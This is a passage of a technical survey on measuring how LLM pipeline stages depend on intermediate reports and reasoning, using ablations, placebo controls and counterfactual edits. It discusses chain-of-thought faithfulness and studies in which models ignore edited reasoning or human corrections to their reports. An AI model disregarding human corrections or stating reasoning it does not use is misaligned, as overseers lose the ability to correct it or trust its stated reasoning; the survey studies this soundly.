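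The shape of the prompt matters most when a model has been trained on prompts that always contain the text under test. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) deals with a model that plays a user who reveals certain things only under set conditions. Every training example listed those conditions, so deleting them might hurt the model simply because it had never seen such a prompt. One remedy was to retrain the model on examples without the conditions. Another was a placebo that kept every field and the total length but attached the user's disclosures to the wrong conditions. The placebo preserves the prompt's shape, but it gives the model false information where deletion would give it none.

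Controls that isolate the effect of a removed component seem to be rare, at least in one field where someone has checked. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 25 ablations from nine studies of models that use semantic knowledge to make predictions from tables. Eighteen of them supported a claim that some component improved the predictions. That claim needs a control that removes the component but keeps the other information, input format, model and learning procedure the same. Only one of the 18 had such a control. Eleven did not, and the published descriptions of the other six lacked enough detail to tell.

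### Control reports

A control report replaces the removed report and keeps only some of its properties. The tester can then restore the missing properties a few at a time to find out which of them affect the decision.

| Control report | Compare it with | A difference shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| No report, and no mention of one | The real report | Everything the report brings with it |
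| An empty slot, with the usual heading and instructions | No report | The format, and the cue to expect a risk report |
| Meaningless filler as long as the report | The empty slot | Length and computing time |
| The real report with its words shuffled | Filler | Relevant vocabulary, such as "invoice" and "fraud" |
| A report about another claim | Shuffled text | Coherent prose, general advice and a recommendation |
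| A report about another claim | The real report | Facts and judgements about this claim |
| A report on this claim that stage 3 writes for itself | The real report | Having a separate stage 2 |

None of these controls is perfectly neutral. Stage 3 might take an empty slot to mean that stage 2 found no risks, or that something has broken.

Filler used to seem a safer control than it does now. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rows of dots did not improve accuracy, but some newer models can use such tokens to work on a problem. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2.5 was told not to reason in words and was shown examples that contained filler. It often produced filler of its own, and when it did, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25 instead. The filler helped only when it came between the question and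 the answer, which is where a risk report usually appears.

Filler can also do harm. *Not All LLM Reasoning Is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 90.6% of the problems. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while adding lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. A tester who used a list of fruits as the control would have concluded that the real report was very valuable. It is safer to try several kinds of filler and check whether the results agree.

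Shuffled text has a similar weakness. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) added a line to each passage in a search index to show where the passage sat in its document, then compared these lines with shuffled ones of the same format, depth and length. On a collection of scientific papers, the search score was 0.125 with the real lines, 0.109 with the shuffled lines and 0.117 with none. The real lines raised the score by 0.008 and the shuffled lines lowered it by the same amount, so comparing only those two would have shown a gain of 0.016, twice the actual benefit.

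A report about another claim is probably the best single control, because it looks like what stage 3 normally reads. Its main weakness is that some of it may still apply to the claim being decided. Any claim can be refused, so a control report that recommends refusal can produce refusals. The tester can reduce this problem by pairing each claim with several other reports, some recommending approval and some refusal. A capable model might also notice that the names and dates belong to somebody else, and either disregard the report or take the mismatch as a sign of fraud.

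Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this kind of control on a debate between five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The control replaced each message from another agent with a message about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length in characters. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones. Accuracy seemed to depend very little on whether the messages were about the question.

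In a second task, the agents needed messages to pool what they knew, because each saw shared evidence that favoured a wrong candidate and only part of the private evidence that favoured the right one. A single agent given all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

| How the five agents answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Voting without messages | 7.7% |
| Debating with real messages | 18.2% |
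| Debating with messages about other cases | 24.8% |
| Guessing among the four candidates | 25.0% |

The real messages strongly influenced the agents, but much of that influence kept them committed to a shared mistake. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time in the control, which used irrelevant messages. An ablation alone would suggest nearly the opposite, that the messages helped, since removing them lowers accuracy from 18.2% to 7.7%. The control was imperfect because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate and the same four candidate names appeared in every case.

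A tester with a small budget can skip most of the conditions in the table. Running the system with no report, with several reports from other claims, and with the real report is enough to separate the effect of receiving a report from the effect of the information it contains about the claim. Experiments on the summaries that agents keep as memory use similar controls.

### An audit that separates content from presence

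Zhang and Emu ran this three-way comparison, plus a fourth condition, on the internal numerical messages that a sender model passes to a receiver, which writes the answer. They replaced the message just before it reached the receiver and kept everything else fixed. The procedure doesn't depend on the message being numerical, so it works equally well for a written report.

The receiver answers each problem with no message, with the sender's message about that problem, with messages about other problems from the same test, and with a message that it has generated for itself using the same amount of computation. If U is the accuracy in each condition, then

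U(this problem) − U(none) = [U(other problem) − U(none)] + [U(this problem) − U(other problem)]

The left side is the overall effect, which is all an ablation measures. The first bracket is the part that remains when the message is about a different problem, and the second is the part that comes from content about the current problem. The equation always holds because U(other problem) cancels out.

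Zhang and Emu applied it to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on three tests: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (school science, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). The effects are in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Problems | Overall effect | Kept by another problem's message | Content about this problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
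| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The first row shows the two nearly cancelling effects from the previous section, which an ablation would have missed. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. This is the best-supported result in the table, with three runs of each problem and four different replacement messages.

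The 15-point gain from communication on MATH-500 amounts to nine more correct answers out of 60. On average, the receiver got five of those nine even when the message was about a different problem. The other four depended on the right content, but the interval for that part of the gain runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points and rests on a single run per problem. A message about the wrong problem may help because it contains methods that suit competition problems in general, or just because it gives the receiver more to compute with. Zhang and Emu's framework includes a further comparison, with a message from a different test, that could help distinguish these explanations.

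With the larger model, both GSM8K effects change sign. Another problem's message now appears to help, and the relevant content appears to hurt. Sixty problems with two runs each are weak evidence that larger models react in the opposite way.

The self-generated messages test whether the receiver needs a separate sender. On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2.00 points better with its own message than with the sender's. The interval includes zero, so there is no evidence that a separate sender helped, even though the content of the message mattered. On MATH-500, the 8B model did only 1.88 points better with the sender's message than with another problem's message, with an interval that includes zero, but 10.00 points better than with its own message (2.50 to 20.00). The sender's message also gave a 10.00-point gain over no message, so the receiver's own message left it no better off than no message.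 For the insurer, a good result with self-written reports would be a reason to consider dropping stage 2, but it would not show that stage 3 ignores what stage 2 writes.

### When accuracy hides the influence

All of those figures are differences in accuracy, which can stay the same even when many decisions change. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a clinical example. Its system predicts whether an intensive care patient's organ function will worsen within 12 hours. The patients seem calm and free of pain but have dangerously low blood pressure, so the evidence conflicts.

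In the rubric stage, GPT-5 draws up a scale of patient states without seeing any patient's data, and the hospital's own system places the patient on it. A local model then requests any further measurements it needs. In the revision stage, GPT-5 suggests how the patient's state might change, and the local system updates it using the actual values. The local model makes the final prediction. Liu and colleagues removed stages from this system and tested each version on 1,000 cases from 881 patients. Each case is one hour of an intensive care stay, and in exactly half of the cases the patient got worse within the next 12 hours.

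| Version | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Average of the two | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.522 | 0.570 | 0.546 | 7,772 |
| Without the rubric stage | 0.498 | 0.566 | 0.532 | 7,459 |
| Without the revision stage | 0.416 | 0.666 | 0.541 | 4,202 |

The true-positive rate is the share of worsening cases that the system catches, and the true-negative rate is the share of the others that it correctly leaves alone. Judged by their average, the revision stage hardly matters. But without it the system catches 53 fewer of the worsening cases and raises 48 fewer false alarms. It flags 375 cases instead of 476, so at least 101 of the 1,000 predictions must have changed. Removing the rubric stage lowers the average more, yet the number of flagged cases drops only from 476 to 466. (Changes in opposite directions could cancel out within that small difference.)

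The average also stays the same only because the test contains equal numbers of each kind of case. In the pool that Liu and colleagues drew from, the patient got worse in about 9% of cases. If the two rates stayed the same in that pool, removing the revision stage would raise accuracy from about 57% to 64%, but the system would miss more of the cases it exists to catch. This doesn't show that the content of the revisions is responsible, since removing the stage also cuts the tokens by 46%. Testing a version with revisions written for other patients would help settle whether the content matters.

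The same thing happens when agents exchange ordinary text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, had three copies of Qwen3-4B answer medical exam questions separately. Each copy then reconsidered its answer, either with another copy's full reasoning or with no message. The no-message condition is a useful control because it keeps the second look and removes only the other agent's contribution. Over 720 pairings, the message turned 86 wrong outcomes into right ones and 75 right outcomes into wrong ones. The net gain was 11, or 1.5 percentage points, although the message apparently made a difference in 161 cases.

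Looking only at pairs in which one agent was right and the other wrong makes the influence plain:

| What the agent saw | Wrong agents who became right | Right agents who became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| The other agent's answer | 38.8% | 19.8% |
| The other agent's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 57.8% |

The agents usually followed the full reasoning, whether or not it was correct. If the tester had recorded only accuracy, the channel would have appeared to have almost no effect.

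Counting changed decisions fixes that problem but doesn't show that content caused the changes. Almost anything that unsettles a model's answers will make some of them right, even if it contains nothing useful. A separate team, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), tested how this affects a common argument for communication between agents in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*. An agent often gets some questions right only with a message and others only without one, so always picking the better answer would improve accuracy a good deal. The argument treats this potential gain as a sign that the messages are useful. The team tried two changes that carried no information about the answer: rotating the order of the options and adding a message about another question. After the team matched the number of changed answers, these changes produced a median of 76% of the potential gain from real messages.

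They also found that the effect of removing a stage can vary greatly from case to case. In a system of three agents, leaving out the verifier on all 2,000 test questions lowered accuracy by 12.8 points. Leaving it out only on the 39.9% of questions where a confidence test allowed it reduced the number of correct answers by five. An insurer that removed the risk report and looked only at the average effect would not learn which claims depended on the report.

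### What removal cannot show

Even a well-controlled ablation compares stage 2's report with a text that contains no reliable information about the claim, so it doesn't show what stage 3 would do if the report's conclusion were different. Two invented versions of the insurance system illustrate the difference. The figures are refusal rates for claims with suspicious invoices.

| | Original high-risk report | No report | Corrected low-risk report |
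|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| System B | 90% | 50% | 88% |

In system A, the claim file alone is enough for a refusal, so deleting the report changes nothing. But when the report contradicts the file, stage 3 follows the report, and an employee who corrects the risk rating will usually get the claim approved. An ablation would miss that dependence however many claims it covered, and an equivalence test could correctly confirm that removal has no effect. Removal can also have no effect when another stage supplies the same information.

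System B becomes stricter whenever it receives a risk report, almost regardless of the rating. Correcting the report cuts refusals by only two points, while deleting it cuts them by 40, which can look like heavy reliance on the rating. Substituting a report from another claim as a control would show that the content hardly matters in system B. It could still leave system A's behaviour unclear, because stage 3 might detect the mismatch and use the file instead. The customer whose invoice has an innocent explanation needs to know what happens when the report about their own claim changes from high risk to low, which only a test that makes that change can show.

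## Editing a report when the right new decision is known

If a tester changes the customer's risk report from high risk to low risk, the resulting approval or refusal doesn't by itself show how stage 3 used the new report. The most precise tests use tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the report. Each edit then has one correct new decision, and the tester can check whether the system reaches it.

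### A checklist with one item flipped

Suppose stage 2 fills in a checklist instead of writing prose. Stage 3 adds up the weights of the items marked true, and the insurer's rule is to refuse any claim that scores 5 or more.

| Item | Weight | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is older than the reported leak | 4 | True | False |
| The policy began less than 30 days before the leak | 3 | False | False |
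| The claim includes no photographs | 2 | True | True |
| The customer made another claim in the past year | 1 | False | False |
| Total | | 6 | 2 |
| Decision | | Refuse | Approve |

The tester flips the first item, leaves the claim file alone and runs stage 3 again. If stage 3 uses the checklist, it must now give a total of 2 and approve the claim. A total of 6 would mean that the edit had no effect. Any other total would suggest that the edit reached stage 3, which then added up the weights wrongly. The tester asks for the total as well as the decision because, with only two possible decisions, any change in the decision looks like the right one.

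Some edits change the total without changing the decision. For example, marking the last item true raises the score to 7, but the claim is still refused. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, call such a change absorbed, or propagated if the decision changes too. They edit the facts of a case, but the distinction is just as useful for edits to a report. With a fixed rule, the tester can work out in advance which edits will be absorbed and use them as controls. *HOLogicBench* (2026) includes 250 law and finance cases, each with one edit that changes the correct decision and one that preserves it. If stage 3 starts approving claims after both kinds of edit, it is probably reacting to the presence of an edit rather than to its content.

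### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Somov and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They chose four benchmarks in which a rule connects the report to the decision.

| Benchmark | Report | Edit | Decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Checklist of 6 to 8 items about a student's chemistry answer | Flip items | Grade | 1,233 |
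| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions about a claim | Flip answers | Supported or refuted | 178 |
| TabFact | Query that checks a statement against a table | Swap columns or operators | True or false | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Trace of the variables in a short Python function | Change a value | The function's output | 788 |

Each model first wrote a report and a decision. If the report matched the benchmark's reference report, Somov and colleagues made a "counterfactual edit", introducing an error that changed the decision the report implied. If the report was wrong, they made a "correction", replacing it with the reference report. They then gave the model the original task again, with the new report already filled in as the start of its reply, and had it add only the decision. The temperature was zero throughout.

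In one RiceChem case, a model marked seven of eight items true for an answer about the ionization energies of silicon and gave a grade of 7. After one item was flipped to false, it gave a 6, as it should have. The items are described as weighted, but the published prompt simply counts the true ones. In a CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains the intermediate value 4 and the output is 8. If the tester changes the 4 to a 7, a model that uses the trace must answer 14, even though the function still returns 8.

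The first measure is self-consistency before any edit. If mᵢ is the model's report on case i, yᵢ its decision and C the rule, then

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second measure also requires the model's new decision, yᵢ*, to match the edited report, mᵢ*:

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

Averaged over the twelve models, the results were as follows.

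| Benchmark | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times | Gap between before and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Somov and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that a model looks consistent but ignores edits. They conclude that the reports act as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

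The gap exaggerates the problem, though. It can never be negative, because the second measure adds a condition to the first. It would also appear in a model that relied entirely on its reports but sometimes made addition errors. If such a model made independent errors in 20% of its answers, it would be right 0.80 of the time before the edit and 0.64 of the time both before and after, a gap of 0.16, which is almost the size of the RiceChem gap.

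Comparing consistency before and after the edit avoids this difficulty. Consistency barely falls on RiceChem, and it rises on TabFact because many models gave results that didn't match their own queries before the edit. The evidence that models disregard edited reports is much stronger for AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, where consistency drops by about 15 points.

Even there, some failures may not come from ignoring the report. AVeriTeC has only two verdicts, so a model that guessed should be consistent about half the time, but Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.13 before any edit. Unreadable output is a more likely explanation than systematic disagreement with its own checklist. The published instructions for AVeriTeC also require the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't specify how to combine the answers, so the model must infer the rule from a few examples.

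### Why larger models did better on rubrics and worse on code

Larger models tended to follow edited rubrics more reliably. On code, the largest Qwen models were the most consistent before the edit and among the least consistent after it.

| Model | RiceChem, before | RiceChem, both | CRUXEval, before | CRUXEval, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
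| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The likely reason is that the tasks differ in how easily a model can reach the decision directly from the input, without the intermediate report. A model can't tell from a student's answer how many rubric items the official grader marked true, and models that graded without a rubric were right only 27% of the time on average. Once the rubric is filled in, the model only has to count, which larger models do better. In CRUXEval, by contrast, the function and its input fully determine the output, so a model that can work through the code by itself doesn't need the trace. Qwen 3 235B had the highest accuracy on this benchmark, 71%. In AVeriTeC, models can also decide without the checklist because the evidence stays in the prompt, and they averaged 82% accuracy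 without one.

Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. After an edit, Llama 3.1 70B matched the altered trace in 47% of cases, the highest rate of any model, compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. The decline with size on CRUXEval appears mostly among the Qwen models, and even there it is uneven.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar dependence on difficulty within a single model. They took reasoning that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, altered one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue, which also gave it a chance to recover from the change.

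| Test | Accuracy with no interference | Wrong answers after altering a step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The alterations differed between tests, so Jia and Mu also compared the same type of alteration across tests. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, 16 times the rate on GSM8K. The model apparently relied on its written steps mainly when it couldn't easily solve the problem without them. But Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer as following the altered step, and a model makes more ordinary mistakes on hard problems anyway. Checking for the specific answer that the altered step should produce would have distinguished those mistakes from answers that followed the alteration.

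Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used known targets. They had Qwen3-4B follow chains of two to six facts about invented names, writing down each name it reached. They then replaced one of those names and worked out where the chain would now end. The model gave exactly that answer after 88.2% of 873 edits. In the test by Somov and colleagues, the output of a model of the same family and size matched the edited code trace in only 22% of cases. The chain task left the original facts in the prompt, but the model continued step by step from the altered name. The code task asked for the final output at once.

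Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that editing text overstates how much a model depends on its own steps. They also ran a test that left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activity at the words of a step with activity recorded from a run with a different fact. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, less often than editing the text did. The lower figure matters for understanding how the model computes its answers, but the text edit is the right test for an employee correcting a report, because the employee also edits the text.

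### Correcting a report and corrupting one

Somov and colleagues found that most models followed counterfactual edits, which introduced errors, more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

Distrust of the report can't easily explain this. A model that checked its reports against the input should accept a corrected report, which agrees with the input, more readily than a corrupted one, which contradicts it.

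A better explanation is that the two kinds of edit involved different cases. Somov and colleagues corrected only reports the model had got wrong and corrupted only reports it had got right, so the cases that needed correcting were harder for that model. If it misread a student's answer when filling in the rubric, it may well misread it again when grading, and the direct route then leads back to the original mistake. The rule may also be harder to apply in those cases, for instance because a trace is longer.

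Corrections can also change more items than counterfactual edits do. In the published RiceChem example, the reference rubric differed from the model's in two items, while the counterfactual example flipped one. The stricter measure can fail a case even when the correction worked. In the same example, the model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. (Somov and colleagues describe this first checklist as supporting a 6, but it lists four true items.) The correction left two items true, and the model then gave a 2, which follows the counting rule in the prompt. The case still fails the stricter measure because the first grade did not follow that rule.

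The tester should try both a correct and an incorrect report on every case, whatever the model originally wrote, to separate the effect of an edit's direction from the effect of the case's difficulty. The edits should change the same number of items and, where possible, change the total by the same amount. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether models really resist correction.

The lower rate for corrections matters to the insurer whatever its cause, because employees will mostly edit reports that are wrong, and those tend to be the difficult cases. A test that only corrupts good reports could make human corrections look more effective than they will be.

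### When the rule is hard or the report is doubtful

If a model answers wrongly after an edit, it may have ignored the report, or it may have read the report and failed to apply the rule. When Somov and colleagues had a program apply the rule instead, the gap fell below 0.03 in most of their comparisons, so failure to apply the rule is probably a substantial part of the problem.

One check is to give stage 3 the edited checklist without the claim file. If it calculates 90% of the totals correctly that way but only 60% with the file, difficulty with the rule accounts for roughly 10 percentage points of the failures, and the presence of the file for the other 30. The shorter prompt may also make the arithmetic easier, so replacing the claim file with an irrelevant file of the same length would improve the comparison. If most of the wrong totals equal the original total, stage 3 is probably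 using the file or its earlier answer, while varied wrong totals suggest bad arithmetic.

Alternatively, the model may have good reason to discount a checklist that contradicts the claim file, but the test would count this as a failure.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave recent models texts that contradicted what they had learned in training. On most of the test sets, the models usually adopted the text's answer, but GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than Gemini and two open models did. Every model was more likely to keep its original answer when it pointed out the conflict. Earlier research summarized in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that models follow outside evidence more when their own belief is weak. A strong stage 3 might therefore resist an edit to an obvious fact but accept one to a debatable judgement.

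In the insurance system, the two conflicting texts are in the same prompt. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 such cases and found a consistent bias towards the evidence that came first. A claim file normally comes before the report about it. If stage 3 follows the report more often when it is moved to the top, some of stage 3's apparent distrust of the report was due to the order of the texts.

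The tester can also avoid the contradiction by editing an item that the file leaves open. If the file doesn't mention previous claims, stage 3 has no obvious reason to doubt the checklist on that point. The tester can mark the item true or false at random, and if the starting total is 4, the one-point difference decides the claim. Comparing these edits with ones that contradict the file would show how much of the resistance comes from the contradiction. The tester can also read what stage 3 writes about its decision. If it writes that it rejected the report because of the invoice date, the report had some influence on its reasoning even though the decision stayed the same.

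### Why a direct intervention is enough

Somov and colleagues connect their method to the front-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for estimating causal effects from observational data. The criterion can work even if an unmeasured factor influences both the cause and the outcome. One condition is that the cause affects the outcome only through the mediator. For the insurer, this would mean that the claim file affects the decision only through the risk report.

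The experiment violates that condition because the models still see the input when they decide, and one of the main findings is that they often use it. If the results depended on the front-door criterion, this violation would undermine them.

They don't depend on it, because the tester sets the report directly and the claim file no longer determines its content. For a given claim file x, the effect of changing the report is

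P(refuse | x, do(M = high risk)) − P(refuse | x, do(M = low risk))

This holds whether or not the file can also affect the decision directly. A strong direct effect may make the difference small, but the difference is still the report's effect for that file.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) applies the same argument to a navigation model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The experiment replaces the reasoning with a fixed text that recommends turning right and keeps the images, instructions and model the same. Any change in the decision must then come from the replacement text, though not necessarily from its recommendation.

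### Reasoning models and closed models

Somov and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 and switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair. A model that reasons after reading an edited report has more opportunity to work out its own answer.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) changed the conclusion at the end of a model's private reasoning and checked whether the final answer followed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave an answer matching the new conclusion only about 20% of the time. After extra reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, another 32-billion-parameter model followed edited conclusions less often than before, by 11 points on GPQA and 32 points on a set of factual questions. Models usually followed the edited conclusion more closely when they had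 to answer immediately, without further explanation.

Closed models are harder to test this way because their providers generally prevent outsiders from editing the private reasoning. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tried to work around this on mathematics problems by presenting flawed reasoning as the model's previous message and asking the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.72% and GPT-5.1 13.25%.

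Despite those scores, GPT-5.1 did respond to the text. To count as faithful, a model had to change its reasoning or answer, and each part of its output had to either agree with the part before or explain the change in position. Both models met the first requirement in more than 96% of cases. GPT-5.1 usually failed the second, often because it treated the flawed reasoning as someone else's and criticized it. Han and colleagues left both results out of their main comparison for this reason.

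In a scaffold, however, the report often comes from another agent. Stage 3 reads it as ordinary input, so a tester can edit it even if the model is closed. A model that criticizes another agent's faulty reasoning behaves much as a careful stage 3 would, and the tester needs to measure that behaviour rather than design the test to prevent it.

The insurer can flip items in its own checklists without knowing whether the originals were correct, because the right decision after an edit depends only on the rule and the edited checklist. Somov and colleagues needed reference reports to decide which reports were correct and to supply corrections, but the insurer needs experts only for the cases it wants to correct.

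### When no rule fixes the answer

Most reports are prose and most decisions don't follow a written formula, but the tester can still predict which way an edit should shift the decision. For example, if the tester edits a report to describe the invoice date as a clerical error, approval should become more likely. The tester should write down that prediction before running the test.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gives a small example. When an AI agent runs out of room for its conversation history, it may write a summary and continue from that. Here, the summary contained an approval requirement that the records did not support. The agent continuing from it asked for confirmation in all four runs with the original summary and in all four with a neutral edit. When the relevant sentences instead stated that publishing needed no approval, it asked in none of four runs. If the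 edits made no difference, there would be a 1 in 495 chance that the four runs without a request were exactly the four with that rewrite. The neutral edit makes it unlikely that rewording alone caused the change. The result is convincing for this summary, but twelve runs of one situation can't show how often summaries have this effect.

The edit should be coherent as well as clear. If the tester changes only the recommendation at the end, stage 3 receives three paragraphs of evidence for refusal followed by advice to approve. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* found that larger models responded more to a new conclusion when it came with plausible reasons, while smaller models responded more to a bare statement of it. Testing a current model with a bare edit could therefore underestimate the influence of a well-argued report.

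Graded edits provide more information than one reversal. The tester might write five reports, ranging from firmly recommending refusal to firmly recommending approval, and have people who haven't seen the decisions check that the order is clear. If approvals rise at each step, the content very probably matters. A sudden jump between the third and fourth reports would suggest that stage 3 uses the recommendation mainly as a yes-or-no signal. The reports should have the same length and format, because differences in either may also affect approvals.

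Where the tester has access to the model's probabilities, the outcome can be graded too. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) replaces an earlier block of text and measures how much the likelihood of a fixed later output changes. A tester could fix the text of an approval letter and compare

log P(letter | edited report) − log P(letter | original report)

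for the same claim file. A positive value means that the edit made that letter more likely. The result depends on the wording of the letter, so the tester should try several wordings.

If the output is a long assessment instead of a clear decision, someone who doesn't know which report stage 3 received should judge which way it leans. A judge who knows that the new report recommends approval may read approval into an ambiguous answer. To check its automatic scoring, *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) had three psychologists apply a fixed rubric to 100 records of agents at work, without knowing which model had produced them or how the automatic judge had scored them. The psychologists and the automatic judge gave exactly the same score on 91.8% of items.

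Such agreement depends on asking a question with a stable answer. Jia and Mu had two people label 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. The labellers agreed every time on whether the altered step had led to a wrong answer. But a language model labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that ended correctly as silently ignoring the alteration, depending on how its instructions defined ignoring and correcting. Asking whether the assessment recommended approval is therefore safer than asking whether stage 3 took the report seriously.

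Numbered scales can also distort the scores that language models give. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on scoring rubrics while keeping the description of each level, and compared the results with a plain repeat of the original scoring. The reversal affected every model it tested as a judge to some degree. A tester who uses a model to score how favourable an assessment is should run both versions of the scale and treat a shift as real only if it appears in both.

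## Rewriting a step and running the rest again

In the tests so far, only stage 3 came after the changed report. When the tester changes something earlier, the stages in between have already run on the old version. Suppose the tester edits the facts that stage 1 extracted so that the plumber's invoice postdates the leak. The tester can keep the risk report that stage 2 wrote from the old facts and re-run only stage 3, or re-run both stages so that stage 3 gets a new risk report.

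### Freezing the later steps or running them again

Changing the extracted facts while keeping the old report measures their direct effect on the final decision, and rerunning stage 2 as well measures their total effect. To find out whether correcting a wrongly extracted date would get a denied claim approved, an insurer needs the total effect, because stage 2 would normally receive the corrected date too.

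Several recent tests of agents change a step and run the rest again. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes a step in a failed run and reruns every later step, and *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten search results and replays the agent's search from there. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which applies the method to ten questions, gives the main reason for rerunning, which is that later reasoning can respond naturally to the change.

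In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) calculates both effects for an artificial system with four steps. Steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. Step 2, a retrieval, returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Step 4, a tool call, copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call.

In a run where the retrieval and the tool call were both 1, the outcome was 1. If the tester redraws the retrieval but freezes the tool call, the expected outcome falls to 0.75. If the tool call runs again too, the expected outcome falls to 0.50. Half of the retrieval's effect therefore passes through the tool call, and that half goes unmeasured when the tool call is frozen.

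Freezing also creates combinations that the system rarely produces. When the new draw changes the retrieval to 0, the tool call would stay at 1 only 10% of the time without freezing. Mahale recommends reporting that percentage alongside the direct effect. The insurer has the same problem if it keeps a report that calls the invoice suspicious next to facts that show nothing wrong with it, because stage 3 may react to the contradiction.

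*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by corrupting one step and cutting off everything after it. On a set of logic problems, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's margin in favour of the correct answer by 84% but increased Gemma 2 9B's by about half. However, the paper compares the shortened text with the complete original, so the result mixes the effect of the error with the effect of the missing steps. Comparing the corrupted text with an uncorrupted one cut at the same place would separate the two effects.

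*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) identifies another way re-execution can mislead. Running everything after a step again also redraws the later decisions at random, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. In Mahale's system, redrawing the irrelevant step 1 lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0.50, exactly as redrawing the retrieval does. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. This is where the outcome became fixed, but it may not be the step that made the difference.

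The illusion comes from comparing many new runs with a single logged one. The tester can instead compare them with runs that keep the step and redraw only what follows it. The changes in Mahale's system are then easy to calculate:

| Step drawn again | Change from the logged run | Change from re-runs that keep the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.45 |
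| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale removes the illusion by reusing the original random draws in the later steps. Useless steps then score exactly zero. The retrieval also scores zero in the one run in ten where the tool call reverses it, because the two halves cancel and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. A zero in one run therefore does not prove that a step was useless.

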